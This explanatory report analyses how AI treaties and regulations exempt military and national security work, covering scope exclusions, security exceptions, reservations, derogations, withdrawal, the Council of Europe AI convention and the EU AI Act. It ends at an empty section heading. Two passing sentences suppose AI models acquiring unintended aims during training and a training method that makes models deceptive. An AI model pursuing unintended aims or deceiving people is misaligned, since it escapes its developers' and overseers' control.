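# National security exceptions, reservations and military carve-outs in AI treaties

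## The ways a treaty can leave out military and intelligence work

A carve-out is any provision that frees some activity, actor or situation from a treaty's duties. Governments have long sought carve-outs for their armed forces and intelligence services, and have won them in treaties on trade, weapons, the environment, space, the sea and human rights. They want to protect their secrets, since a defence ministry that reports what it is building also informs its rivals. A government that cannot keep its secrets under a treaty may decide not to join. *Making and Bending International Rules* (Pelc, 2016), a study of escape clauses in trade law, describes a more general reason for exceptions. Room to escape in hard times works as insurance, so states accept deeper commitments and more of them join.

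Governments negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) face the same demand, but the bargain is harder to judge because of how developers build the most capable AI systems and how many different people can then use them.

### One model for the hospital and the army

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. Developers produce it through a training run, a very large computation that adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training gives a general-purpose model broad abilities, such as reading documents or writing software, and each user then chooses the task. A hospital can use the model to summarise patient records and draft a staffing plan, and an army can use exactly the same model to summarise intercepted messages and plan the movement of ammunition. Either may train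 it further, but there may be little about the original training run that marks it as medical or military.

The central question for a treaty on frontier AI is whether it can leave out defence work and still reduce risk, since that risk may arise in military or state projects. Too few states may sign a treaty that covers their armed forces, but an exemption may leave out the projects that members fear most.

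An invented rule can help distinguish the legal devices: *each party shall report every AI training run above a set amount of computing power.* *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a similar rule. Each state would have to report any run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps of a computation), including runs it conducts itself, to an international technical body before the run begins. The report would have to include all the training code and data.

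Drafters disagree about how much computing power should trigger monitoring or licensing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and those that give figures set the threshold between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Computing power is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the training run.

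Even without a carve-out, the rule would not give the other parties certainty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism in existing regulation for checking that developers report their computing power accurately or disclose every run. The other parties would know only what a state chose to tell them and what their own intelligence services found out.

### What a state takes on when it joins

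Most of the ground rules for treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which had 119 parties in May 2026. The United States has signed it but never ratified it. A government that signs a treaty usually endorses the text and signals that it means to join, and it accepts the treaty's duties when it ratifies. Years can pass between the two steps. The European Union signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the first binding international treaty on AI, in September 2024 and ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

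Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state in that interval must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its essential aims, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. A signatory of the reporting treaty would not have to file reports yet, but it might break Article 18 if it spent the interval helping others to build a hidden training site.

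Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every party to perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 no party can use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. For example, a defence ministry could not cite its country's official secrets act to justify not submitting a report the treaty requires.

A treaty rule that requires states to report "every AI training run" covers a defence ministry's runs by default, unless a carve-out exempts them. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, readers give the words their ordinary meaning in context, which includes the preamble and annexes, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They turn to records of the negotiations afterwards, to confirm a reading or to settle one that remains obscure or absurd. The ordinary meaning of "every AI training run" includes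 military runs, and the ministry is part of the state that made the promise.

In harder cases, whether military work is covered depends on the treaty's purpose. Suppose an army buys a finished model and trains it further, using enough computing power to pass the treaty's reporting threshold. If the parties wanted early warning of new and dangerous abilities, the run should be reported. If they wanted only a register of commercial developers, the answer is less clear. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice also matters if it establishes the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. If every party left its military runs out of its reports for ten years and none objected, a state could argue that they had agreed to a carve-out without writing one.

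### Five devices, one reporting rule

Viñuales (2016), in *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, distinguishes seven techniques by which international law keeps a rule from applying to a situation. A slightly different set of five is more useful for military and intelligence work, because it includes the statements states make when joining a treaty and their right to leave it.

| Device | Who triggers it | When | Do other parties learn of it? | Can anyone review it? | Does the duty revive? |
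|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Nobody; the negotiators write it into the text | From the first day, for all parties | They can read the clause, but get no notice of its use | A tribunal with jurisdiction can ask whether the activity falls inside the excluded class | No, because it never applied |
| Security exception | The state that relies on it | Whenever that state departs from a duty | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the wording, from full review to none | Yes, once the security grounds lapse |
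| Reservation | One state, for itself | On joining | Yes, in writing | Other parties can object; some treaties give a court or committee a role | Yes, if the state withdraws the reservation |
| Derogation | A state in an emergency | While the emergency lasts | Usually, by formal notice | Often, by a court or monitoring body | Yes, when the emergency ends |
| Withdrawal | The state that leaves | After a notice period | Yes, in advance | Seldom, though other parties may dispute it | Only if the state rejoins |

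**Scope exclusion.** The drafters can add a sentence to the reporting treaty such as "This treaty does not apply to activities for national defence." Investment treaties contain similar clauses. *Permission to Act* (Henckels 2020) quotes one between Singapore and the United Arab Emirates under which concessions to extract energy resources "shall not be covered". The defence ministry then files no report and gives no reason, so the other parties cannot tell whether it has carried out no training runs or twenty. The exclusion can also outlast the military purpose. If the ministry trains a model and later hands it to the health service, the run was outside the treaty when it took place, and no report ever falls due unless the treaty requires a late one.

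**Security exception.** The duty covers the ministry, but a separate clause lets the state depart from it to protect its security. Officials would have to decide for each run that secrecy meets the clause's conditions, and would be wise to record their reasons. How much other states learn depends on how the clause is drafted. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on trade in goods, is a security exception. In GATT's *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982), the members agreed that states taking trade measures under the article should inform the others "to the fullest extent possible".

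That decision leaves intact the first part of Article XXI, which lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. This does little damage in a trade treaty, because importers notice a new tariff whether or not anyone announces it. But the reporting rule requires only information, so if the GATT clause were copied into it, a ministry could withhold every report the rule requires.

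Treaties also vary in how far a tribunal can review a state's use of a security exception. Some clauses cover only measures "necessary" for security, so a tribunal can test whether a measure was necessary. Others leave that judgment, wholly or partly, to the state concerned. Henckels also cites a trade agreement between the United States and Peru under which a tribunal must find that the exception applies whenever a party invokes it in certain proceedings.

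A scope exclusion and a security exception can exempt the same training run from a treaty, but only the exception requires the state to justify the run. Bartels and Paddeu (2020), introducing a collection of essays on exceptions, illustrate the difference by comparing killing a mosquito with killing a person in self-defence. Both acts may be lawful, but only the second calls for a justification. They also stress that a complaining state must normally prove that a duty covers the conduct, while a state relying on an exception must prove that the exception applies. This burden of proof can decide a case about secret work, because under an exclusion a rival would have to prove that a run it has never seen was not for defence.

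The line between exclusions and exceptions can blur. Henckels argues that exceptions are permissions, which limit what the treaty requires in the first place, and that tribunals should decide whether one applies as a preliminary matter instead of treating it as a defence. On that view, a ministry that invoked an exception would not start out in breach of the treaty and have to justify its conduct. Drafters who want the ministry to bear that burden should therefore say so in the treaty, since calling the clause an "exception" may not be enough.

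A state can also exempt itself through a **reservation**. Under the Vienna Convention, this is a statement a state makes when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, which purports to exclude or change the legal effect of a provision for that state. (Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses the word more loosely, for provisions that allow later changes to a treaty.) The defence ministry would have to persuade its own government before ratification, because the state cannot add a reservation afterwards. The foreign ministry would then notify the other states in writing that the country will not report runs by its armed forces. The other states would know from the start that this country had exempted its military runs, but they would not be told about any particular run.

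A reservation exempting a state's military runs from a treaty's reporting duty must pass certain tests, chiefly that the treaty does not forbid it and that it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If it passes, other states ordinarily have twelve months to object before their silence counts as acceptance. The reservation is also reciprocal, so a state that need not report its military runs to others cannot demand reports of theirs. An objection may achieve little, because if the objecting state still lets the treaty take effect between the two, the reporting duty does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation, and the military runs still go unreported. The reserving state can withdraw the reservation at any time, and the duty then applies to its armed forces in full.

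**Derogation.** A government may be willing to report in peacetime but not during a war. Derogation clauses, best known from human rights treaties, let a state temporarily suspend specified duties in an emergency. Jain and Gupta describe them as setting the conditions under which conduct that would otherwise violate the treaty is justified. To stop reporting, the ministry would need a real emergency, a clause that permits suspension of the reporting duty, and normally a formal notice giving reasons. The other parties would then know when and why reports stopped, but not what the ministry was training.

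Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, suspending a treaty releases the parties from performing it during the suspension. If an AI treaty's derogation clause followed that rule, the duty to report training runs would resume when the emergency ended, but states would never have to report the runs they carried out during it. Unlike a curfew, a model trained during an emergency still exists afterward, so the clause would need to expressly require states to report those runs once the emergency ends.

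**Withdrawal.** Finally, a state can leave the treaty. The ministry cannot ask its government to withdraw from the reporting rule alone, because under Article 44 a state must withdraw from the whole treaty unless the text or the parties allow otherwise. The government would also lose its right to the other parties' reports. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or all the parties consent. In the first two cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice, and its duties continue until the withdrawal takes effect.

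Proposals for AI treaties differ on how much notice a country must give before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months and a declaration that extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because members would need to be able to respond in about that time if a country outside the treaty suddenly began to catch up. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. With twelve months' notice, the withdrawing country's defence ministry would spend another year reporting every large training run it starts, and its rivals would have that year to prepare.

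Once a state has left the treaty, reporting stops and the remaining parties have to rely on their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the departing state to surrender its large clusters of AI chips, or make them permanently inoperable, during its notice period. They concede that barriers to exit are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and continued its weapons programme under United Nations sanctions. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate.

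## How existing AI agreements exclude defence and national security

AI negotiators have mostly used the scope exclusion. The fullest example is in the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Eleven other states, including the United States, Israel and Japan, joined the negotiations. Parties to the convention promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no computing power threshold and no limit on model capabilities. But it is the first binding treaty on AI, so anyone drafting a defence clause for a treaty on frontier AI is likely to start from its wording.

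### What Article 3 takes out

Article 3(1) requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private actors' AI activities and declare how it will do so. These activities run from a system's design to its retirement. They include building models and fine-tuning existing ones, according to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024). Without the exclusions later in Article 3, the convention would cover a defence ministry's training run.

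Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence excludes national defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A government may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, whereas defence is excluded for every party. The clause applies "with the understanding that" these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. According to the Explanatory Report, the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the work, so it covers private contractors as well as intelligence agencies. The convention still covers ordinary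 police work unless national security is at stake.

Commentators sometimes misquote these provisions. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024), a critique from the International Commission of Jurists, quotes Article 3(2) as protecting "national interests" instead of "national security interests". A country's national interests include its steel industry and fishing grounds, so the error makes the exemption look far wider than it is. The critique also quotes Article 3(4) as excluding "activities" instead of "matters", which makes that exemption look, if anything, slightly narrower.

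For frontier models, the convention's research exemption may matter as much as its military one. Under Article 3(3), the convention "shall not apply to research and development activities" on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". A company training a new model is doing research and development on a system that nobody can use yet. The convention therefore mostly does not cover training, even by civilian developers, although a rule requiring states to report every large training run would apply at this stage.

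Despite the research clause, parties must still exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research. According to the Explanatory Report, systems should in principle comply with the convention once they are released, "including in regard to their design and development". The exemption for civilian research is therefore temporary. The Explanatory Report has no equivalent statement about defence work. If a defence ministry gives a military model to a health service, the convention covers the new use, but neither the convention nor the Explanatory Report expressly extends that coverage to the model's earlier training.

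### A training run with two purposes

The Explanatory Report states that the security exemption applies to an activity only so far as it relates to national security, and that dual-use systems, which serve both civilian and security purposes, stay inside the convention "insofar as these are intended to be used for other purposes".

This works well enough for a finished product. Suppose a border agency buys a face recognition system and uses it to catch foreign agents at one desk and shorten queues at another. The agency can apply the convention's safeguards at the second desk and not at the first.

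A training run is harder to divide between national security and other uses. If a company trains a general-purpose model for sale and an intelligence service later becomes a customer, the security exemption should not cover the training, because the company intended other uses from the start. But if the intelligence service pays for the run and plans to license the model to hospitals afterwards, both purposes exist from the start and the same computation serves both. The government would presumably decide for itself which purpose counted. The dual-use passage also applies only to national security. The Explanatory Report's paragraph on defence contains nothing similar, so a state could argue that a military training run is a defence matter whatever else the model is for.

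The weight of the Explanatory Report is uncertain because it opens with a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Stoyanova (2025) argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that interpreters may still use it under the Vienna Convention, because states negotiated and adopted it together with the treaty.

### Four drafts and the text that replaced them

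A January 2023 draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention already excluded AI for national defence, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, a commentary on that text. The draft of 18 December 2023, the last public one before the final reading, still offered four competing clauses on national security.

| Version | What it covers | Must the activity be necessary? | Who decides? | Place of international law |
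|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Designing, developing, using or decommissioning AI to protect "essential" national security interests, including by foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence work | No | Not stated | A condition ("if"), together with respect for democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | Designing, developing or using AI in activities that seek to protect an "essential" national security interest; the mention of intelligence work is in square brackets, as still disputed | No | Not stated | A condition ("if"); no mention of democratic institutions |
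| Option B | Any measures to protect national security interests, essential or not | Yes, in the party's own view | The party ("it determines") | Measures must be consistent with it |
| Option C | AI activities that protect "essential" national security interests; the party restricts particular provisions | Yes | Not stated | A condition ("if") |
| Adopted Article 3(2) | AI activities "related to" protecting national security interests, essential or not | No | Not stated | "With the understanding that", together with respect for democratic institutions |

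Option C was effectively a security exception, because the convention's duties would have applied to intelligence work and a government could have restricted them only where the activity was necessary. Option B also used the word "necessary" but let the government judge this, much as trade treaties do with the phrase "which it considers necessary". Options A and A2 had no necessity requirement and relied on the word "essential" to keep the exemption narrow.

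The adopted clause keeps Option A's structure but not its limits. It drops the word "essential" and covers activities "related to" protecting national security, rather than only those that protect it. It also replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which may be the most important change. Suppose an intelligence service uses AI for unlawful mass surveillance. Under Option A, the state would have failed a condition of the exemption, so the convention would apply to the surveillance. Under the adopted wording, the state can argue that lawful conduct is an assumption of the convention rather than a condition of the exemption, and that it has therefore broken its human rights treaties but not this convention.

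The defence clause widened too. The December draft excluded AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". A model still in training is not yet in use, so a critic could have argued that the convention covered military development until deployment. The later wording, "matters relating to national defence", leaves little room for that argument.

Outsiders cannot tell which governments wanted these changes. When Stoyanova asked the negotiating committee's secretariat about the preparatory documents, it told her that states' positions are not public. The drafting group also met without observers. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) recalls that the group settled the last compromises on scope too late for the full committee to debate them meaningfully. Babická and Giacomin do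 identify one influence, reporting that the European Commission lobbied to explicitly exclude systems developed exclusively for security and defence, to match the exclusion in the EU's AI Act. All three paragraphs had almost their final wording by 20 March 2024, when the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers agreed to send its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the Assembly for an opinion.

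In its opinion, also titled *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed deleting Article 3(4) and covering security and defence in a single clause based on Option C. The clause would have let a state restrict how the convention applied to its armed forces, but only for activities "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". Ævarsdóttir, who drafted it, had removed the word "essential" and kept the necessity test. That seems the right priority, because a government can call almost any security interest essential but would find it harder to show that a particular AI project was necessary to protect one. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 without either amendment.

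### "Other law still applies"

Civil society groups had opposed the exemptions for more than a year by then. In a joint statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), some asked the negotiators not to exempt any AI systems for defence or national security. Ævarsdóttir records similar objections from Amnesty International, the European network of national human rights institutions and, in March 2024, the signatories of an open letter against "blanket exemptions". The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked only that any exemption have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. In another letter, to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, the signatories wrote that if Washington feared a clash with American law, it should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards.

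Defenders of the text had two replies. One was that defence lies outside the Council of Europe's mandate. The drafters took the wording of Article 3(4) from the organisation's founding Statute, which excludes matters of national defence from its work. This constraint is real, but it does not justify Article 3(2), because the Statute has no such limit for national security. Ævarsdóttir points out that the organisation's updated data protection convention covers data processing for national security, with some exceptions. She argues that the mandate does not settle the defence question either, since human rights treaties already apply to military conduct. Babická and Giacomin add that the European Convention on Human Rights lets states derogate from some rights in wartime, which would make little sense if the convention did not apply to war.

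The other reply was that exempt activities remain subject to the rest of international law. The Explanatory Report makes this point about both security and defence, and describes the AI convention as a way to apply existing human rights duties rather than create new ones. A European intelligence service that uses AI to watch a journalist is still accountable under the European Convention on Human Rights. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, a position paper from the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations, objects that the treaty is open to countries worldwide, and parties outside Europe are not bound by the European Convention. Many have other human rights obligations, but their citizens cannot take them to the court in Strasbourg.

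Even in Europe, the exempt agencies are not subject to the procedures that the AI convention adds, such as documented risk assessment and independent oversight of compliance. Under Article 24, states report only on what they do to carry out Article 3(1), so no government has to tell the others how often it relies on the security exemption. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or by other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic power to hear a complaint. The adopted clause does not specify who decides what counts as national security, and in practice each government will usually decide for itself.

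This second reply would not work for a frontier AI treaty. Human rights law is older than the AI convention and binds intelligence services whether or not the convention does. No comparable body of law obliges a government to report a large training run or to stop one, so if a frontier treaty excluded defence, little other law would cover the excluded activities.

The convention is not yet in force, although some websites say that it is. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. Article 30 requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five, and the convention needed at least four more.

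### "The non-military domain"

In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI in general, on a proposal led by the United States. The non-binding resolution concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and a definition in its preamble limits that term to systems "in the non-military domain". The same definition lists the stages of a system's life, including design, development and testing.

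The resolution therefore covers development, but only of systems already classed as non-military. A crop-monitoring tool or a missile guidance system is easy to classify. A frontier model in training is not yet either military or non-military, unless it is classified by who is paying for it, and the resolution does not specify whether to use that test.

The General Assembly applied the same limit in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts assess evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Dialogue is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. The exclusion may do less harm to a scientific body than to a treaty with reporting duties. If the panel learns from company research that a training method makes models deceptive, a defence laboratory that uses the method can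 act on the finding too. But the panel has no mandate to ask the laboratory what it has seen, even though an accident there might be the most useful evidence.

### The separate talks on military AI

Governments discuss military AI in separate talks. The oldest of these concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. As Ævarsdóttir recounts, the Parliamentary Assembly endorsed a proposal in 2023 to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other weapons with some autonomy. The Assembly said the parties to the convention were the right body to agree the rules.

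In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Governments continued the discussion at the UN in 2026. They also meet at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which began in The Hague in 2023 and produce voluntary principles that only some participating countries endorse. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

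In direct talks in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two years later, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, noted that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. The public accounts also differ. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". An understanding described by only one side can still influence behaviour, but neither government could easily prove that the other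 had broken it.

### What falls between the two tracks

A defence ministry could train the most capable model in the world and, without connecting it to any weapon, use it to break codes and design its successor.

The Council of Europe convention does not apply because the matter relates to national defence. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue cover only non-military AI. The talks on autonomous weapons cover systems that select and attack targets, and the model does neither. The ministry could also honour the Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it, by having an officer approve every military decision that draws on the model's output. The White House Accord of September 2026 does not help other countries either, because it is a voluntary agreement within the United States.

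The civilian and military tracks leave a gap at the training stage, which matters most for frontier AI. Civilian instruments exclude military work, and the military talks mostly concern weapons and battlefield decisions, which come after training. A model may acquire dangerous abilities, or aims its developers did not intend, before any commander gives it a task.

Military AI is still subject to some international law. Resolution 79/239 covers its development, but only affirms existing law. The most relevant existing law is Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state developing a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers could dispute whether a general-purpose model is a means of warfare. Even if it is, Article 36 requires a review of whether armed forces could use it lawfully,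 but not of whether its developers can control it. The United States has never ratified the protocol, and states that carry out reviews have no duty to disclose the results.

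## Exempting uses or exempting development

Drafters of a frontier AI treaty would have to choose between exempting military uses of AI and exempting its development. The Council of Europe's negotiators did not face this choice because they excluded defence as a subject. A use-based carve-out depends on what people use a finished AI system for, such as planning an attack or reading intercepted messages. A development-based carve-out depends on who builds or trains a model, or for what purpose.

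The choice between exempting uses and exempting development matters because the builder and the user of a general-purpose model may have different purposes. Suppose a company trains one model for office workers and a defence ministry trains another for codebreaking. If the treaty exempted defence uses, it would still cover both training runs. If it exempted defence development, it would cover only the company's.

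### Five stages of a model's life

A model passes through roughly five stages. Training produces its parameters. In testing, the developer and sometimes outsiders measure what it can do and how it behaves. Internal use begins when the developer's staff start using the model, for example to write code for its successor. Sale gives other people a copy of the model or access to it, and in deployment they use it for their own tasks. The stages overlap, since developers keep testing models they have already sold.

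| Stage | With a use-based carve-out for defence | With a development-based carve-out for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Covered, whoever trains the model | Exempt if a defence body trains the model or the purpose is defence |
| Testing | Covered | Exempt along with the training |
| Internal use | Covered for a company; a ministry could call its own internal use defence work | Exempt if the clause treats it as part of development |
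| Sale | Covered, though some clauses exempt sales made only for defence | Covered, at least once a ministry passes its model to civilians |
| Deployment | Exempt for defence tasks, covered for others | Covered even for defence tasks, unless the treaty has a use-based carve-out too |

The reporting rule applies at the first stage, so a purely use-based carve-out would not exempt any runs from it. A development-based carve-out would exempt every run that a state could attribute to its defence ministry. Oddly, though, an army that had bought a commercial model would still have to follow any treaty rule at the last stage that required human approval for certain decisions. Governments would probably ask for both carve-outs, which is roughly what they got in the Council of Europe convention by excluding "matters relating to national defence".

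Drafters could easily misclassify internal use. A ministry that uses a model to design a better one is using a finished system for defence, but it is also developing AI. A clause that exempts "use for national defence" without defining it might therefore also exempt some of the most consequential development work.

### What "exclusively" does in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a detailed use-based carve-out. The Act is a regulation, which binds companies and public bodies in the EU directly, but governments negotiated its defence clause much as they would a treaty clause.

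The first drafts of the EU AI Act exempted development as well as use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have exempted AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a critique of the drafts by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, added national security. The final Article 2(3) omits the word "developed". *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) quotes the adopted version, under which the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies equally to private contractors and ministries.

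Much then depends on the word "exclusively". Recital 24 in the Act's preamble deals with mixed cases. If a company sells an image recognition system only to armies, the Act does not apply. If it sells the system to both armies and police forces, the purpose is no longer exclusively military and the company must comply, although the armies' own use stays outside the Act. If a police force uses a system built for the army, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act and the police must make sure that it complies. Under the recital's last sentence, an army's use of a civilian product for defence, with or without modifying it, falls outside the Act.

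In the last case, the phrase "in so far" in Article 2(3) confines the exemption to the military use, so having one military customer does not exempt a product's other uses from the Act. The recital's opening sentence could suggest otherwise because it omits the word "exclusively", but recitals only guide the interpretation of EU legislation and cannot override its articles.

One official reason for the exclusion is that defence policy is subject to public international law, which the drafters considered a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This reason supports exempting battlefield use, but it hardly applies to training, for which international law provides little beyond weapons reviews.

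Another limit of Article 2(3) matters more for frontier AI. The article exempts AI *systems* but does not mention general-purpose *models*, which the Act treats as components of systems. The research exemptions in the same article name both, so a court could treat the omission as deliberate. A provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must generally keep technical documentation. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A company that sells a frontier model to the European public owes these duties even if an intelligence service is among its customers.

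A defence ministry that trains a model for its own use has not placed it on the market, so it owes none of the AI Act duties triggered by that step, even without the military exemption in Article 2(3). The trigger therefore works like a carve-out for development, though nobody has labelled it as one. A treaty that copied this trigger would not cover the ministry's training run, even if it never mentioned defence.

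The least certain case is a model that a company supplies only to an intelligence service. The company has arguably placed it on the market, and the exclusion does not mention models. But Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, and the company would surely rely on that.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A week earlier, an amending regulation took effect that postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Many of those duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*,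 a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and the Act takes full effect in 2028. Most duties on high-risk systems therefore do not yet apply in late 2026, although those on models do.

The defence exclusion remained after the amendments. In September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) described the Act as excluding defence "entirely", which is true of purely military systems but not of mixed ones.

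### Where national security ends and public security begins

The EU exclusion covers intelligence services but not ordinary police work, so its scope depends on the definition of national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about communications data, the Court of Justice of the European Union defined national security as including the prevention and punishment of activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU legislation defines public security in much the same terms, as protection from a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

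The court distinguished threats to national security from threats to public security by their nature, seriousness and circumstances. As Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. She adds that nobody can apply this test in advance, when building a system or putting it on the market. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argues that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating a drug gang and one for investigating a bomb threat. Its example is Pegasus, spyware nominally meant only for national security that police forces allegedly also used and abused.

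Governments and the court also disagree about private companies. In the 2020 judgment, the court confined the national security exemption to purely governmental activity, so EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private firms. Article 2(3) makes no such distinction. Vogiatzoglou argues that the article therefore contradicts the court's case law, which ranks above the Act, and that a future ruling could narrow it. For now, the Commission and national authorities must supervise the boundary of the exemption, and countries may draw it differently.

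She doubts that the exemption will have much practical effect. Intelligence services often lack the money and skill to build AI without industry. To use the exemption, a supplier serving both police and intelligence services would need one product that complied with the Act and another that did not, and a product for security customers alone might not be profitable. Her argument is plausible for a small European supplier, but less so for a frontier developer whose security customers include the United States government.

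### The same model with two different trainers

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to the public, including in Europe. A year later, an intelligence agency buys a copy, fine-tunes it on classified reports using 10²¹ FLOP (one fifty-thousandth of the original computation), and runs it on a classified network.

Under a reporting treaty with a use-based carve-out, the company's government reports the original run, and the analysts' work on the classified network is exempt. The fine-tuning is harder to classify. It changes the model's parameters, so it is training, but the agency could call it preparation for a particular use. The classification makes no difference here, because the fine-tuning takes 10²¹ FLOP and even the lowest proposed reporting threshold is 10²². If the agency used 10²³ FLOP for further training, it would cross that threshold, and the other parties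 would learn of the run only if the treaty classed fine-tuning as development.

A development-based carve-out gives nearly the same result. The company trained the model for general sale, so its government reports the training run, and only the agency's further training is exempt from reporting. Similarly, under the AI Act, the company must meet the duties for general-purpose models, while the agency's use is exempt. The agency may still have to obey EU data protection law if, for example, internet companies first collected the personal data it processes.

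If a defence ministry instead trained the model from the start, with the same code, data and computing power, the result could be practically the same model. Anyone who tested or stole it would find little difference. Under a use-based carve-out, the ministry's government must still report the training run before it begins. A development-based carve-out exempts the run, the tests and perhaps the internal use as well. The AI Act imposes no duties on the model because the ministry does not sell it.

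The ministry could also hire a company to do the training. The treaty would still cover the run if the carve-out depended on who trains the model, but not if it depended on purpose. Under a purpose-based carve-out, a company with a small defence contract could exempt its next general-purpose run by describing it as defence work. Drafters could require an exclusively military purpose, but they could test for that only on the day the run began, and plans can change afterwards. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued that it is impossible to identify in advance a technology developed exclusively for national security, which is hard to dispute for general-purpose models.

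### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

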